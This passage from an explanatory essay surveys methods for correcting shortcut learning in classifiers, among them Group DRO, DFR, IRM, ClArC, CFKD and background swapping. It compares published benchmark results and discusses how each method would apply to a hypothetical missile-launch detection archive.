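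Group DRO alone doesn't prevent memorisation, and once a network has memorised the rare examples, their loss is close to zero and the algorithm has almost nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a setting, because networks usually do worse on new examples from small groups. In the launch archive, that would add $C/5$ for a group of 25 and about $C/22$ for a group of 475.

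On Waterbirds, Roder and Schweighofer measured a worst-group accuracy of 82.2% with Group DRO and 74.9% with ordinary training. When they removed the 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds from the training set, Group DRO fell to 27.6%, below the 33.4% of ordinary training. Only two groups remained in the training set, and a rule that uses only the background does well on both.

### Retraining the last layer

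In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), a correction that takes less computation. Developers train a network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except its last layer, and retrain that layer on a set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The method assumes that the network has learned the intended features but gives them too little weight. The experiments that compared SGD with Adam support this assumption, since refitting the last layer greatly improved both networks.

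In Roder and Schweighofer's test on Waterbirds, DFR reached 90.7% accuracy in the worst group, well ahead of Group DRO. Without the mismatched birds, DFR reached only 15.1%.

The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. Its examples should preferably be new to the network. Delzer and Bender had so little data that they took the balanced set from the training pictures, and in most cases the network already classified all 32 of them correctly. The loss was so small that retraining hardly changed the last layer.

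### Looking for a cue that holds across sources

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, doesn't require anyone to label the spurious cue. Instead it requires data from several sources, called environments, in which the cue is more reliable in some than in others. The network consists of a part $\Phi$ that extracts features and a classifier $w$ that uses them. Training looks for features for which the same $w$ is the best choice in every environment $e$:

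$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$.

In the coloured-digit experiment, the best log-odds weight for colour is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in one training set and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other, so no single weight is right for both. The best weight for shape is 1.10 in both sets, so a classifier that uses shape alone meets the condition. When the researchers reversed the colours, IRM scored about 67% and ordinary training scored 17%. The ceiling for shape alone was 75%.

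The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version penalises any improvement that an environment could get from rescaling the network's output. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that this version failed on some variants of the task, most clearly when colour was the stable cue. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested the original IRM code on digits with two colours for each label. IRM did no better than ordinary training, although a network given the digits in grey solved the task perfectly. If no colour appeared with both labels, colour predicted the label equally well in every environment, so the penalty did not discourage the network from using it.

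Rosenfeld and colleagues criticized IRM on theoretical grounds in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their linear model, IRM is guaranteed to discard the spurious features only if there are more environments than spurious features. For nonlinear networks, they showed that IRM can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data, in which case ordinary training also works. A launch site has several spurious features, so two or three collections of launches might be too few even in the linear case.

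### DomainBed and the problem of choosing settings

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a test suite called DomainBed and used it to train 45,900 networks. It compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image collections, each time testing on pictures from a source left out of training. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best specialised method 67.2%. Scores were also close on the camera-trap pictures collected by Beery and colleagues, at 47.2% for ordinary training, 47.9% for IRM and 49.3% for the best method.

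Their results on the coloured digits help explain why IRM had looked so much better before. Every method has settings that somebody has to choose, such as the strength of IRM's penalty.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training source held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Pictures from the test source | 58.5% | 70.2% |

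(Each figure averages three trials with different test sources, and only one of these reverses the colours as in the original experiment.)

Using colour gives a network a higher score than using shape on pictures held out from the original training sets. A developer who chooses IRM's settings by that score therefore tends to choose settings that keep the shortcut. IRM's lead of nearly 12 points appeared only when the researchers chose its settings with labelled pictures from the test source. To do the same for launch detection, a developer would need labelled records from the next conflict before it began.

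DomainBed doesn't show that Group DRO is useless, because it defined the groups as whole sources. The Waterbirds tests defined them by both label and background, which gave the algorithm much more specific information about the shortcut.

Later comparisons are also mixed. Delzer and Bender cite several in which ordinary training sometimes equalled or beat the specialised methods. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, and recommends choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the developer's own problem. Developers of a launch classifier would probably have to build that benchmark themselves.

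### A comparison with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender tested five corrections under conditions closer to those of a launch archive. They used 1,000 pictures for each of four tasks, 800 of them for training. The spurious cues were the brightness of the background, the opacity of a watermark, a person's gender and the hospital that supplied a tissue sample. In one version of each task, the cue matched the label 98% of the time, which left eight training pictures in each of two rare groups. In another version, only one group was rare. A fifth task used 1,507 pictures of ovarian follicles, whose size is a natural but unreliable sign of their maturity.

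Besides DFR and Group DRO, they tested two methods from a family called ClArC. Both look for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that represents the cue. One way to find it is to take examples of a single class and subtract the average activations without the cue from the average with it. P-ClArC then removes that direction from every example. If $a$ is the activations, $z$ the average without the cue, and $v$ has length 1, the new activations are

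$$a'=a-v\,\big(v\cdot(a-z)\big)$$

RR-ClArC leaves the activations as they are and retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to changes along $v$. Either method can also remove useful information if the intended property is partly encoded along $v$ too.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new exceptions to the shortcut. An image generator alters each picture just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether the altered picture still belongs to its original class. If it does, the generator must have changed something irrelevant to the class, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label.

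Averaged over all nine datasets, the results were:

| Correction | Mean accuracy over the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Lowest worst-group result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1.5% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 4.8% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 14.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 32.6% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 36.2% |

Every correction helped on average, but even the best left more than a third of the worst group misclassified. The ranking needs some caution because Bender helped to develop CFKD, and its teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods never received. DFR had no fresh data, and Group DRO started from a network that already relied on the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start of training. CFKD failed on one version of the tissue task, where worst-group accuracy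 fell from 42.1% to 36.2% and the researchers could not find out why.

The validation sets held only two pictures from each rare group except the follicles, so accuracy in each of those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A version of the classifier that classifies only 30% of a rare group correctly has a 9% chance of getting both pictures right, and the more versions developers try, the more likely they are to choose a poor one that scored perfectly by luck. The two ClArC methods are especially prone to this because they have many settings to try.

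All the methods except CFKD also needed group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these by grouping saliency maps with SpRAy, the method that had exposed the padding around aeroplanes. The labels were nearly perfect when the cue was background brightness. For the watermark, only 6 of the 30 pictures they assigned to one rare group belonged there, and for gender they got no usable labels. Launch records usually include the site, so place would be easy to label, but a cue that nobody has recorded, such as a quirk of one sensor, would be much harder.

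### Swapping the background

Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap needs no exceptions in the training data. For Waterbirds, it started with 287 pictures, about 5% of the training set, in which people had marked the patches containing the bird. A detector trained on these marks separates bird from background in the other pictures. Software fills the hole that each bird leaves, and during training it pastes the bird onto a randomly chosen background.

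Without the mismatched birds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%. The best competing method reached 79.1%, even though it had the exact outline of every bird. But Waterbirds is a favourable test, because its makers pasted birds onto backgrounds and AutoBackSwap produces the same kind of picture. In a collection of computer-generated dog pictures, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3% on one of the hardest tasks and made no real difference on one of the easiest.

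It is safer for the detector to mark too much of the picture as bird than too little. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply when the marks covered only patches that lay entirely inside the bird. This would leave parts of the bird in the background pictures, where they could mislead the classifier. The method of filling the hole mattered less, and using the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points.

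More variety in the training pictures doesn't help by itself. Roder and Schweighofer also tried heavy augmentation, which blends pictures and changes their colours at random. Without the mismatched birds, augmentation lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, which helps if the developer is lucky enough to remove the spurious ones.

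### Simulated launches and the marks of the simulator

Synthetic examples can fill an empty group, but they can also introduce a new cue. Suppose developers simulate 900 launches from unusual places, half of them missiles, so that the four groups in the invented archive are equal in size. Simulated tracks may be slightly smoother than real ones, and a network can learn to recognise such differences, as the X-ray networks recognised hospitals. It could then classify real launches by place and give simulated launches the opposite label to the one their place suggests. This rule would be right on 950 real launches and all 900 simulated ones, or 97.4% of the total, whereas classifying by motion would score 85%. It would still get every real launch from an unusual place wrong.

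Simulating launches from usual places as well would not fully solve this. With 225 simulated launches in each group, the classifier could judge real launches by place and simulated ones by motion, and score about 90%. This rule would score higher than the motion rule on a random held-out test.

Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, try to prevent networks from learning such marks. Software that builds a synthetic picture can record which pixels come from the object. Let $M$ be 1 for those pixels and 0 elsewhere. If $f_y$ is the network's score for the correct class, training minimises

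$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\alpha\,\big\|(1-M)\odot\nabla_x f_y(x)\big\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual loss, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The penalty is large when small changes outside the object affect the score. If an image generator has edited a photograph's surroundings, the software compares the two versions and treats the pixels that hardly changed as the object. Nagano and colleagues report that the method worked for classifying images and for locating objects and actions.

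A small gradient means only that small changes to the background barely affect the output, so a network could pass this check and still respond to a complete change of background. The penalty also can't remove marks inside the object. That matters little when the object is a real bird in an edited photograph, but in a fully simulated flight the simulator also generates the acceleration. If the acceleration is unrealistically smooth, the penalty will steer the classifier towards that smoothness.

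Developers might do better to move real flights to new sites in the data, which would be the equivalent of background swapping. They could keep the recorded acceleration, assign each flight a random site and heading, and recalculate what the satellite would have measured. If they process every training flight this way, including those that end up back at their own site, artifacts of the recalculation will appear in every group and won't help predict the label. This method assumes that the rocket would have accelerated the same way elsewhere, which is only roughly true because its path depends on its destination. The published trials used pictures and recordings of human movement, so the effect on launch tracks is unknown.

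### What a launch archive could supply

| Correction | What developers must supply | Whether a launch archive could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, Group DRO | A group label for every example, and examples in every group | The site is usually on record, but the group of missiles from spaceports may be empty |
| DFR | A balanced set with group labels, preferably kept out of training | At most 100 launches in the invented archive, which would use all 25 unusual missiles |
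| P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | Examples with and without the cue in at least one class | Yes, if any missiles or launchers flew from unusual places |
| IRM | Several sources in which the cue's reliability differs | Perhaps, by country, period or sensor, but there may be too few sources |
| AutoBackSwap | A way to separate the cue from the object | Only in part, because the site affects a missile's apparent motion |
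| CFKD | A generator, and a teacher who can judge altered examples | No, this would take a flight simulator and expert analysts |

AutoBackSwap and CFKD can work even if the archive contains no counterexamples to the shortcut, but both rely on outside knowledge. AutoBackSwap requires developers to know that the background is irrelevant, and CFKD requires a teacher that can recognise a missile wherever it is launched from. A few real counterexamples would still be valuable, because without them nobody could check whether the correction had worked on real launches.

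### When the labels are the problem

All these corrections change how a classifier predicts the label, so they can help with a data gap but not with a specification gap, such as the difference between detecting a missile and detecting an attack.

One remedy is to collect new labels, such as a direct measure of illness in place of medical costs. In launch detection, this is possible for conventional attacks but not for nuclear ones.

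If the right labels don't exist, the developers can describe the output more narrowly, as in the proposed display that would have read "flash". This requires no retraining, but operators under pressure may still read more into the words than the classifier can support.

The system can refer the remaining question to a person, but the classifier's confidence is a poor guide to which cases to refer. In the worked example, an analyst could take the launches where place and motion disagree, and the classifier would be about 99% right on the rest. If launch habits then reversed, the classifier would be just as confident about those remaining launches but usually wrong. The crew would have to review every launch the system identifies as a missile to find out whether it is part of an attack. The Space Force's figures imply about five real events a month, which would add little work, but in a war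 there could be hundreds.
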